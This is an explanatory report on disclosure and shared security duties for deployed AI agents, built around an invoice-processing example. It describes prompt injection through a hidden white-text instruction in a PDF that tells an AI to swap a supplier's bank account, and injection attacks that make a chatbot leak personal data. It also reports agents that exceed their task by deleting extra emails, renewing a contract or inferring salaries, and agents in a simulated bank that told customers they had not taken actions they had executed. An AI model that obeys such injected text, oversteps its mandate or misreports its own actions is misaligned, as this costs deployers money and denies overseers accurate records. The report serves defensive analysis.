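# Disclosure and documentation standards for deployed AI agents

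## What a deployed AI agent is made of and what can be disclosed about it

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out through other programs. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to the text it receives. A chatbot sends that output to a person, while an agent sends some of it to software that treats it as a request, such as to open a file, send an email or pay a bill. The software returns the result, the model responds to it, and the loop continues until the task ends or a person has to step in.

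The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, said so in a submission to CAISI, the AI standards centre at the US standards agency NIST, and described agents as systems that "can determine what actions to take and then take them" on a user's behalf.

Agents hold passwords, read private documents and sometimes move money, so people other than their developers have to make security decisions about them. A company has to decide whether to buy an agent and what to let it access, and an employee has to decide whether to approve the actions it proposes. Information for these decisions can include downloadable model files, source code, written reports, activity logs and notices of flaws.

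### The four parts and who controls them

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month by email. It installs an agent that opens each message, reads the attached PDF, finds the supplier in the company's records, checks the amount against the purchase order and prepares a payment. An accounts clerk gives the agent its work and reviews the results. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar product that watches a mailbox, drafts purchase invoices and waits for human approval before posting anything to the accounts.

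Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts, and the wholesaler's agent has all of them.

| Part | In the invoice agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model that the agent reaches over the internet | The model provider, which trains it and decides when to replace it |
| Harness | The software around the model: standing instructions, memory of earlier invoices, the code that passes on tool requests and pauses for approval | The agent developer, here an accounting-software firm |
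| Tools | Functions for reading email, extracting text from PDFs, editing supplier records and scheduling payments | The agent developer or outside suppliers; the deployer often chooses which to switch on |
| Environment | The mailbox, supplier records, shared drive and bank connection within the agent's reach | The deployer, here the wholesaler, which grants the permissions |

In practice, one firm may hold several of these roles, and the parties' security obligations to one another are a separate matter from who holds the controls. Tools are the part that everyone is most likely to lose track of. Anthropic warned CAISI that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change the tool's behavior after a customer has approved it, and that the agent has no way to tell. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the suppliers of models,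 memory services and tools among an agent's possible attackers.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what the harness includes. Anthropic describes it as the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines it more broadly as everything that mediates between the model's output and an external action, including session records, memory, approval gates, and crash recovery. The broader definition is more useful here because a developer that published only its instructions would leave out the code that determines whether a payment goes through. Liu compared more than a dozen agent systems and found that they differ most in features that outsiders cannot see, such as how many permission checks precede a tool call.

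### Why the model alone does not settle the behaviour

Even extensive safety tests of a model may not show how the wholesaler's agent will behave, because behavior can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models on 156 customer cases in a simulated bank, running each model under five harnesses. A scoring program checked the actions they executed against the bank's rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% of cases right when a second instance of the same model reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's manual instead of having the text supplied. This drop moved it from first place among the four to last. Another model's scores stayed within two points across all five harnesses.

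Memory also had a small effect. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised the rate of rule violations across the four models from 9.6% to 11.1%, while the reviewer lowered it to 6.4%. The models were mid-sized and could run on a bank's own premises. The pattern is only suggestive, because the formal test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

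Studies of what agents can do have reported larger differences between harnesses than studies of whether agents follow rules. *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, found that changing the harness alone moved one model's score by up to 18 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar differences, including 14 to 16 points for the model Grok 4 on a standard set of programming problems.

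Some of the measured difference between harnesses is probably noise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three commercial-grade coding harnesses, then repeated the same combinations unchanged, which earlier studies had mostly not done. On the hardest 45 tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same combination. The large effects that remained were specific to particular pairings of model and harness. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model.

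Measured safety seems to follow the same pattern. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the gap between a model's best and worst harness averaged 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for DeepSeek V3.2, although the harness accounted for no more than 2.5% of the overall variation in any model's results. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of harness affects safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones. Because the harness may matter a great deal or hardly at all, evaluators have to test the model together with the harness it is deployed with, which a report on the model alone does not cover.

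An agent's permissions and tools affect how much harm a mistake can do. If the wholesaler's agent misreads an account number, the result is only a bad draft when the agent is limited to writing drafts, but with a payment tool it sends money to a stranger. Anthropic's submission gives cases in which no attacker is involved and nothing malfunctions. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, meaning only last month's emails from that person, and the agent deletes both sets. In another, an agent without email access finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Both agents act within their permissions, but a list of those permissions would at least have shown the second agent's deployer that calendar access is also a way to send messages.

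### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is a further setting that a developer can turn up or down. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they take one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed environment and walk it through all five levels. The invoice agent can make the same trip:

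1. Operator. The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for help, say to summarise a long invoice.
2. Collaborator. The clerk and the agent divide the pile between them. The clerk can edit the agent's plan and take over any invoice halfway.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences along the way. The clerk can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
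4. Approver. The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that calls for sign-off, such as a payment above a set amount.
5. Observer. The agent pays the invoices. The clerk can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, and that is all.

Microsoft's product seems closest to the fourth level, since it stops for uncertain cases and for steps that Microsoft classes as high-risk. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the company intends to eventually make some steps in the process optional, depending on configuration. A customer could then raise the agent's autonomy by changing a setting, without changing the model.

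An agent's autonomy level is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but very little power to act. The fourth level also doesn't guarantee real oversight. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve everything without looking, and Anthropic reports that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts.

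The names of these levels can also mislead, because an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses some of the same words for the role of the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two scales side by side. Level 2 on the older scale is "AI as a consultant", while level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale has the user as the consultant. A developer that discloses a level therefore needs to name the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' user-centred levels and calls for stricter governance at higher ones.

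### Prompt injection

Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler a PDF invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. The PDF also contains an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI system reading it to replace the supplier's bank account number with another. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent extracts all the text and may follow the hidden instruction. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes nearly this case and notes that employees cannot reliably check invoice details by hand at scale.

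The weakness comes from how language models work. The developer's instructions and the invoice reach the model as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, which had a similar problem until programmers learned to send commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

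Test results have improved a great deal since then. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, attacks on a web-browsing agent had a success rate of 31.5% per attempt without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The model was the same in both cases, so a buyer who knew only its name could not tell which rate applied. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed about 0.05% of the time against attacks typed directly into the chat, and more often against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content,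 such as an invoice.

Two percent is a low rate for a single attacker who gives up after 15 tries, but it is less reassuring for a mailbox that anyone in the world can write to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by a plausible story. For example, an invoice might include a polite note that the supplier has changed banks, which would also fool many human clerks.

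So the remaining protection has to come from limits on what a deceived agent can do. *A2AS* suggests requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. Microsoft's agent can create a record for a new supplier, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it, which leaves time to call the supplier's finance department. Both limits are outside the model, and a customer learns of them only if the developer describes them or lets someone inspect them.

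### Openness, documentation and access

A developer that calls its agent "transparent" may be referring to openness, documentation or access, each of which can exist without the others. Openness means that other people can obtain and use the thing itself, whether that is the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds) or the harness code. Documentation is a description of the thing. Access means that a chosen party may examine it, usually on conditions, without any right to pass it on.

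OpenHands, a coding agent, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, are open in this sense. Liu lists both under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and run the code. But the code does not show which mailbox or bank connection a particular company has attached to the agent.

A vendor can tell customers a lot about an agent without showing them its instructions or code, as Microsoft did with its Payables Agent. A preview version of the agent's FAQ said that its instructions "aren't visible to users", but described its capabilities and limits and reported 150 test cases for accuracy and 240 for safety, including prompt injection. The FAQ gave no pass rates, so customers could not tell how often a prompt injection hidden in an invoice succeeded. Documentation also goes out of date quickly. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses.

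Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure for access, called an autonomy certificate. The developer gives an outside body a working agent in a private test deployment, along with evidence that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body runs its own tests and issues a certificate naming the maximum level. Other developers see the certificate but not the agent's internals. A new tool or environment can void the certificate.

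Which records an auditor can see matters as much as whether the auditor gets access at all. In 26% of rule violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just executed. An auditor who received the conversations but not the record of actions would have counted those cases as correct refusals.

### Who can act on a disclosure

The recipients of disclosures have different powers. The wholesaler, as deployer, can withdraw a permission, demand a different setting or decline to buy. The clerk, as user, can reject a payment or stop a task. An independent auditor can test the developer's claims, and a regulator can order changes. Public disclosures reach both researchers who look for flaws and the fraudster with the white text. The owner of a website the agent visits, such as a supplier's portal where it collects invoices, can limit or block automated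 visitors, but only after recognising them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 30 agents it examined do not identify themselves as AI by default.

The same disclosure can be valuable to one of these parties and useless to another. Downloadable weights would let a researcher study how the wholesaler's model responds to hidden instructions, but they wouldn't help the clerk about to approve a payment. The clerk needs an on-screen notice that the account number came from the invoice and differs from the one on file. Each kind of disclosure should therefore be judged by which party can act on it and what that party can then do for security.

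## How security duties are divided and what each party must tell the others

A company can act on what it learns about an agent only if it knows which parts of the agent's security it is responsible for. Cloud computing raised the same problem more than a decade ago, when many companies moving their data onto machines run by Amazon and other providers assumed that the provider would take care of security. The industry settled on a division called shared responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, gives the usual summary, in which the provider handles security "of" the cloud (the hardware and the software that divides it among customers) and the customer handles security "in" the cloud (its own data, accounts, settings and applications).

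How security duties are divided depends on the product. A company that rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) secures nearly everything it puts on them, while a company that subscribes to a finished application (software as a service, or SaaS) mostly has to manage its accounts and data. Platform services (PaaS), which supply the building blocks for an application, fall in between.

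Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, gives an example of a customer neglecting its share of the security duties. In June 2017, Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records from a storage folder on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's systems worked and the access controls were available, but the customer hadn't switched them on.

### Why agents strain the cloud model

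The cloud model assumes two parties and a division of duties that is clear to both. The wholesaler's invoice agent involves the company that trained the model, the accounting-software firm that built the agent, the suppliers of its tools, the wholesaler itself and perhaps a cloud host. None of them alone determines what the agent does, since the same model can follow the rules under one harness and break them under another.

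OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work isn't held up. If the vendor and the amount are both permitted, the payment goes through. But the renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do. In its filing to CAISI, Anthropic described an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it had permission to read. In either case, an investigator who checked the model, the software and the permissions separately could find all of them working correctly.

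SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an industry analysis, proposes dividing duties by the stages of a decision rather than by the layers of the system. This means identifying who asked for the result, who gave the agent its authority, what the agent did, what changed as a result, and who puts things right. The analysis also distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility is the job of operating a control, accountability is the duty to answer for the result, and liability is the legal question of who bears the cost. In a single incident, each may fall to a different party.

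### CoSAI's five layers

The most detailed division of security duties so far is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. CoSAI's announcement (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, so some of the companies that would carry these duties helped write them.

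The central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI sorts the components into five layers and lists the evidence that each layer's accountable parties should be able to produce. It also splits the agent developer's role between an "agentic provider", which supplies the framework on which agents run, and an "application developer", which builds the product on it. The table applies the layers to the wholesaler.

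| Layer | In the invoice agent | Accountable parties | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | The wholesaler's rules for using the agent, and the regulations it has to meet | Deployer | AI policy, risk register, training records, audit reports |
| Information | Invoices, supplier records and what the agent may remember | Deployer, model provider | Privacy assessments, dataset descriptions, records of where data came from |
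| Application | The harness, the tools and the approval steps | Application developer, agentic provider | Design documents, safety tests, tests of the human override, activity data |
| Platform | The servers and services that run the model | Cloud provider, model provider | Outside audit reports on security controls, guardrail settings, register of models |
| Model | The model and its training | Model provider | Model cards, training-data documents, reports of attack tests |

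In the third column, four of the five layers list one or two supply-side companies, and three layers list two names. Listing two names doesn't strictly break the one-party rule, because the rule applies to components, not whole layers. For the agent's plug-ins and data connections, for example, the application developer is accountable and the deployer is responsible for carrying out its part. For identity and access management, the deployer is accountable and the cloud provider operates the systems.

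Some components are hard to assign to one party. CoSAI assigns an owner to each kind of text that reaches the model. For a SaaS product, it makes the customer accountable for user input and the application developer accountable for documents that the agent retrieves. When the agent retrieves a supplier's invoice from the wholesaler's mailbox, the invoice seems to fit both categories, and it is also the document most likely to carry a prompt injection. The wholesaler and the developer would have to agree on who screens it.

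The evidence column is in effect a list of disclosures, because customers have no other way to check most of these things. CoSAI would require model providers to supply at least model cards, training-data documents, bias evaluations, results of attack tests and a component list. Agentic providers would document how their agents behave and how a person can override them, and provide an outside auditor's report on their security controls. Vendors might give all this to customers privately, so they could meet CoSAI's requirements and still publish very little.

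### Evidence that rises with autonomy

CoSAI asks for more evidence as people become less involved in the agent's work. It grades agents from L0 to L5 on a scale adapted from the one car makers use for automated driving.

| CoSAI level | What the person does | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Does the work, or starts each action | User or deployer | A list of which tools the agent may use, and ordinary logs |
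| L2–L3 | Approves plans (L2) or watches the agent work (L3) | Application developer | Also proof that approvals or guardrails work, records of attempts to cross boundaries, and quarterly tests of the override |
| L4–L5 | Handles exceptions (L4) or reviews afterwards (L5) | Application developer and agentic provider together; the deployer for the limits it sets | Also permission matrices with regular reviews, stop tests every month or after each deployment, full action logs including messages between agents, and tests of every escalation step |

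At L5, CoSAI adds continuous monitoring and exercises, held at least quarterly, in which testers attack the agent's decision limits. Escalation ranges from automated guidance when an agent crosses a minor threshold to an emergency shutdown ordered by an executive. A deployer can use the permission matrix to see what the agent can reach, the stop test to check whether the off switch works on the current version, and the action log to reconstruct what happened.

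CoSAI's levels don't match the L1 to L5 scale of Feng and colleagues, although CoSAI cites their paper. An invoice agent that stops for a signature before every payment is closest to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. On CoSAI's scale it is probably L2, where the agent executes after approval. A buyer who reads "level 4" in a brochure might therefore expect monthly stop tests for a product that requires only quarterly ones, or the reverse.

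Like Feng and colleagues' scale, CoSAI's measures an agent's independence, not its power. CoSAI's own example of an L4 agent is one that produces scheduled reports, so its standard would require monthly stop tests and full action logs for a fairly harmless job. The invoice agent, which moves money, could face fewer requirements. Anthropic instead recommends that safeguards increase with what an agent can reach, and OpenAI asks deployers to identify the most consequential thing an agent can complete before someone else has to decide. A deployer would do well to apply that test alongside CoSAI's levels.

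A more serious problem is that the rule of one accountable party no longer holds at L4 and L5, where people intervene least. At those levels the agentic provider takes on what CoSAI calls "shared accountability" with the application developer. For L5, CoSAI proposes a contract clause covering the results of decisions that cross domains. Its announcement describes a financial firm whose procurement agent negotiates supplier contracts. The platform provider would own the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer would own the guardrails on what it can agree to, and the firm would own the business rules. CoSAI wants the parties to decide before deployment who is accountable if the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept.

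### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI illustrates its division of duties with a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot gives out personal data. CoSAI names four accountable parties and describes their duties more fully than the information they need from one another, but most of that information can be inferred from the duties.

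The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the base model is to injected instructions and for describing known weaknesses in the model card. The card stays accurate only if the provider hears about attacks that work against real products. Developers and deployers are usually the ones who can see those attacks, so they have to report them to the provider.

The cloud or platform provider must keep its customers' processes apart, so that a break-in at one doesn't spread to the rest. CoSAI also expects it to notify customers of incidents on its platform and to let them set how long logs are kept. The deployer must say which retention rules apply to its chatbot. Otherwise the logs that would explain the leak may be deleted before anyone looks for them, or may hold personal data longer than the law allows.

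The application developer had the best chance of preventing this leak. It was responsible for the guardrails, the checks on incoming text and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. To build these, it needed the model provider to tell it how often prompt injection succeeds with safeguards on. Even a low rate is a reason to restrict each conversation to the logged-in customer's record, so that a successful attacker would obtain only their own data. The developer also needed the deployer to tell it what each database field contained and how sensitive it was.

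The deployer had to classify the data, decide which data the chatbot could access, and have a plan for incidents. To make a sensible decision about access, it needed the developer to describe what the chatbot queried and what safeguards limited a visitor's access to the database. Without that description, a deployer might believe its chatbot read only order numbers and see no reason to restrict access to the table of home addresses.

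CoSAI expects that, without such a division, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud provider will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model's limits. Instead of arguing about fault, CoSAI would have them determine which controls failed and who repairs each one. That is an improvement for the engineers on call, since all four parties can start work at once.

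It helps less where no control has failed, as with the subscription renewal and the inferred salaries. Those cases lacked a description of the task, which only the deployer could supply. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. The developer can build such a limit only after the wholesaler explains that "process invoices" does not include signing contracts.

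Tool suppliers are another weak point. None of the eight roles CoSAI describes is specifically for the operator of an outside tool that the agent reaches over the internet. The application developer is accountable for such connections but depends on the operator to announce changes. Pik writes that most people who maintain these tools don't think they owe the deployer anything, and describes one security team that found fourteen connected tool servers. Three had sent out updates in the previous week that nobody had reviewed, and one had gained a capability since the team approved it. Anthropic points out that a tool installed locally stays at a version the user can inspect, which makes unannounced changes much less of a problem.

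### Who answers for the outcome

The chatbot case leaves four parties accountable, which does little to help the person whose address leaked. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released in June, addresses this problem. The alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, already had a catalogue of 247 control objectives for AI, divided among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Agent 3SRM maps those controls onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and adds an "Agent Owner", who has final accountability for everything the agent does and can't delegate it. Where an agent hands work to sub-agents, Agent 3SRM defines a chain of accountability between them.

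The wholesaler would presumably be the Agent Owner in this case. CoSAI and the alliance address different questions, and their answers can be combined. CoSAI's table would make the developer responsible for repairing a missing access check, and the Agent Owner would be accountable to outsiders for the leak. To explain the leak, the owner needs enough information from all the other parties, including logs from parts of the system it doesn't run.

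OpenAI takes a similar position as a vendor, writing that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It divides security duties according to who operates the agent. If a company runs the agent on its own infrastructure, the company looks after the software, credentials and access controls, while OpenAI or another provider supplies the model's responses and processes the data sent to it. If the provider runs the agent, the provider takes on more of the work of securing the service and keeping customers separate, but the company still decides who may use the agent, which data it reaches and when a person must approve an action. A platform that stores passwords must protect them, and the customer must limit and check the access they give.

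A Canadian case about an ordinary chatbot supports the same conclusion. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. CoSAI reports that the airline lost in 2024 and had to pay $812.02. The ruling concerned what a company owes its customer, not how a deployer and its suppliers would divide the damages, which could be much larger for an agent that spends money.

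Anthropic's division into model, tools, harness and environment is looser than any of these. In its filing to CAISI, Anthropic does not say who owns each part. It expects model developers to make models more resistant, and deployers to confine the agent, limit its access, monitor it and keep logs.

Pik, whose company sells security tools for agents, presents a clear split in which the model provider owns the model and the deployer owns the other three layers. Neither of Anthropic's two texts assigns the layers this way. *Trustworthy agents in practice* urges customers to choose tools, data, permissions and environments carefully, but it also says that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". Pik's split wouldn't fit Anthropic's own products either, because Anthropic builds the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, and reviews a directory of tools for its customers.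 In CoSAI's account of finished applications, which is closer to how the wholesaler bought its agent, the provider is accountable for the technical side of every layer, and the customer is left with governance, usage rules and data.

### Whether the division pushes risk onto customers

Critics suspect that vendors like shared responsibility because it lets them pass the hard part of security to users. Late in 2025, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* warned users about a Windows feature that lets agents act on their files. It explains that prompt injection could lead an agent to leak data or install malware, and recommends that users "understand the security implications" before enabling the feature. ArnoldIT's *Microsoft Demonstrates Its Commitment to Security. Right, Copilot* (2025) quotes the critic Reed Mideke, who said that the industry has no idea how to stop prompt injection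 and described its solution as "Shift liability to the user".

The complaint has some force. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes an Ars Technica report that Microsoft declined to answer when a journalist asked what users should do to protect their devices. The warning was accurate, but users had to make a decision without the information they needed to make it well.

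Researchers who report flaws have met the same attitude. The company behind Security Boulevard's opinion piece found ways to steal data through several AI tools, and writes that vendors "almost universally" replied that it wasn't their problem and treated prompt injection as outside the scope of their security programmes. The piece names no vendors and its author works in the industry, so it is weak evidence of how common the response is. There is a similar public dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the security firm OX objects to making developers responsible for the safety of inputs, while Anthropic's only on-the-record comment is that the behaviour is "expected".

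CoSAI's framework doesn't support such a broad refusal, since it makes model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection. But a provider can meet much of that duty by documenting the weakness, and documentation can shift risk to customers. *AI Governance Roundtable #1* (Norhashim) reports a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and universities, who thought that a developer's liability might rise when it alone knows about a system's flaws and might fall when others have access to that information. A vendor that publishes its attack success rate helps customers protect themselves, but can also argue that they accepted the risk. That argument is fair only if the customer could have acted on the number. The wholesaler can add a confirmation step for changed bank accounts, but a home user who reads that agents may "hallucinate" can do little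 except leave the feature off.

### How well users check what they approve

Approval prompts are the clearest case of a duty falling to the person least able to carry it out. Most of the public data comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. In its filing, Anthropic reported that experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals about twice as often as new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same research, puts the rate for new users at about 20% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, and Anthropic concludes that oversight "has moved" rather than shrunk. The Decoder is more skeptical and reports that they don't intervene much more often.

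The filing has no figure for how many prompts users approve. A widely repeated figure, 93%, comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Pik's summary describes those prompts as "approved without reading", but Anthropic counted approvals and did not measure reading. It did write that people stop paying close attention over time. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* concludes more cautiously that many of the approvals are not meaningful reviews. Pik also cites a "clarification rate of just 16.4%" as a sign of failed oversight, but that is the share of turns on which Claude stops to ask the user a question during the most complex tasks, and it is more than double the rate for the simplest ones.

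Later evidence supports Pik's general point better than the 93% figure does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

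The testers may have been careless because they had no codebase of their own to lose, though they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check at the time. Still, the result is so low that it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for approval prompts to look like a dependable safeguard. Users do seem to pay attention to some requests. By August 2026, they approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A deployer that wants a person in the loop will probably get more from asking users to review one readable plan than from sending them many separate prompts.

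At L2, CoSAI asks for proof that the approval process works. A test like Anthropic's, which plants dangerous requests among ordinary ones, would show the deployer how well the process catches them, while a screenshot of the approval prompt would prove very little. The deployer also needs to know whether its staff see the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and administrators can set a different default for the whole organisation.

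In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, which moved a task that users had performed badly to the vendor. This is some evidence against the charge that duties only move towards the customer. The customer now needs to know how often the check fails, which varies by test. The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment and 7% of attacks devised by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened it. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

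### Accountability without a penalty

A vendor's check or a customer's approval does not settle who pays when a dangerous action gets through. CoSAI's framework defines who is accountable and what evidence demonstrates it, but explicitly leaves the consequences to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI therefore cannot enforce monthly stop tests if a developer skips them.

Contracts can fill part of the gap, mostly for customers with bargaining power. Norhashim reports that banks, which regulators hold directly liable for failures of their AI systems, negotiate specific terms with developers. Smaller customers may only be able to accept or refuse a standard contract, though laws against unfair terms partly limit the risk it can pass to them. The cost in dispute may also be hard to calculate. SiliconANGLE notes that restoring a database after an agent's mistake doesn't settle which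 of the agent's payments, messages and changed permissions should stand. Someone has to review them, and the contract should name that person and give them access to the logs.

Voluntary rules can gain force in other ways. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 responses to the same NIST inquiry that Anthropic answered. They expect that a published NIST standard, even a voluntary one, would become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and be used in government purchasing and insurance. CoSAI's evidence lists have less authority than a NIST standard, but insurers could already adopt them. For now, a wholesaler that wants to see the results of its agent's stop tests has to ask for them before signing the contract.

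## What publishing a model's weights allows others to check

A customer that asks its vendor for evidence usually has to trust what the vendor sends. If the model provider has published the model's weights, anyone can download the model and run some checks without the cooperation of the vendor or the provider. These checks cover only the model, and how much they can show depends on what else the provider publishes.

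### Degrees of openness

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, calls this misleading. A programmer can read source code to see what it does, but can learn little from billions of weights without running the model.

The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source software licences, has written an Open Source AI Definition. As the OECD quotes it, the definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. They must also have access to the "preferred form" for making changes, which for AI includes more than the weights.

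The Open Source Initiative (2026) then spent three months helping governments agree on terms. On 29 May 2026, G7 digital ministers approved a non-binding vocabulary with four degrees of openness.

| G7 term | What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use | How the model behaves, within the licence's limits |
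| Open Weights AI | The same, under a licence without restrictions | How the model behaves, including in modified versions that anyone may share |
| Open Source AI | Also the training code, and either the training data or a detailed description of any data it cannot share | How the developer trained the model |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Also all the training data | Whether particular material was in the training data |

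OSI's definition corresponds roughly to the third row. Many well-known "open" models belong in the first row. One is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 under a licence that the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework divides a release more finely, into 17 components, including evaluation code, data descriptions and a research paper. A buyer told that a model is "open" should ask which components the developer has published.

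### What people can do with the weights

The simplest use of published weights is to run the model privately. A wholesaler could then process supplier invoices without sending them to a model provider. The cost depends heavily on the model's size. For *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosting services, TokenRhythm Technologies ran models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on a single data-centre chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Ventor-QTest* that even for the older Kimi K2, the official guide specifies at least 16 chips for one common setup. Most companies that want to use a model of that size will rent it from a host.

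A downloaded model also stays the same until the person who downloaded it changes it, so a laboratory can repeat a safety test months later on the exact version another laboratory used. Hosted models can change without notice, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out in *Model Equality Testing* (2024).

People who download a model's weights can confirm that they have the same version by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, nobody altered the file in between. A match doesn't show that the model is safe or that the developer described its training honestly. Customers can't run this check on a hosted model because they never receive the file.

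The hash also has to cover the files that accompany the weights. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from vLLM, which makes software for running models, advises users of Kimi K2 to choose versions released after particular updates to the chat template, which it identifies by their hashes. The chat template is a file that arranges instructions and tool descriptions into the text the model receives. An older template could make an agent's tool requests fail even though the weights were correct.

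Researchers with the weights can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes an invoice. Hosted services normally don't return these numbers. Researchers could look for a pattern in them that appears when an invoice contains a hidden instruction. If the pattern is reliable, the harness might be able to use it to stop the agent before it prepares a payment, although a pattern found in known attacks may not appear in new ones.

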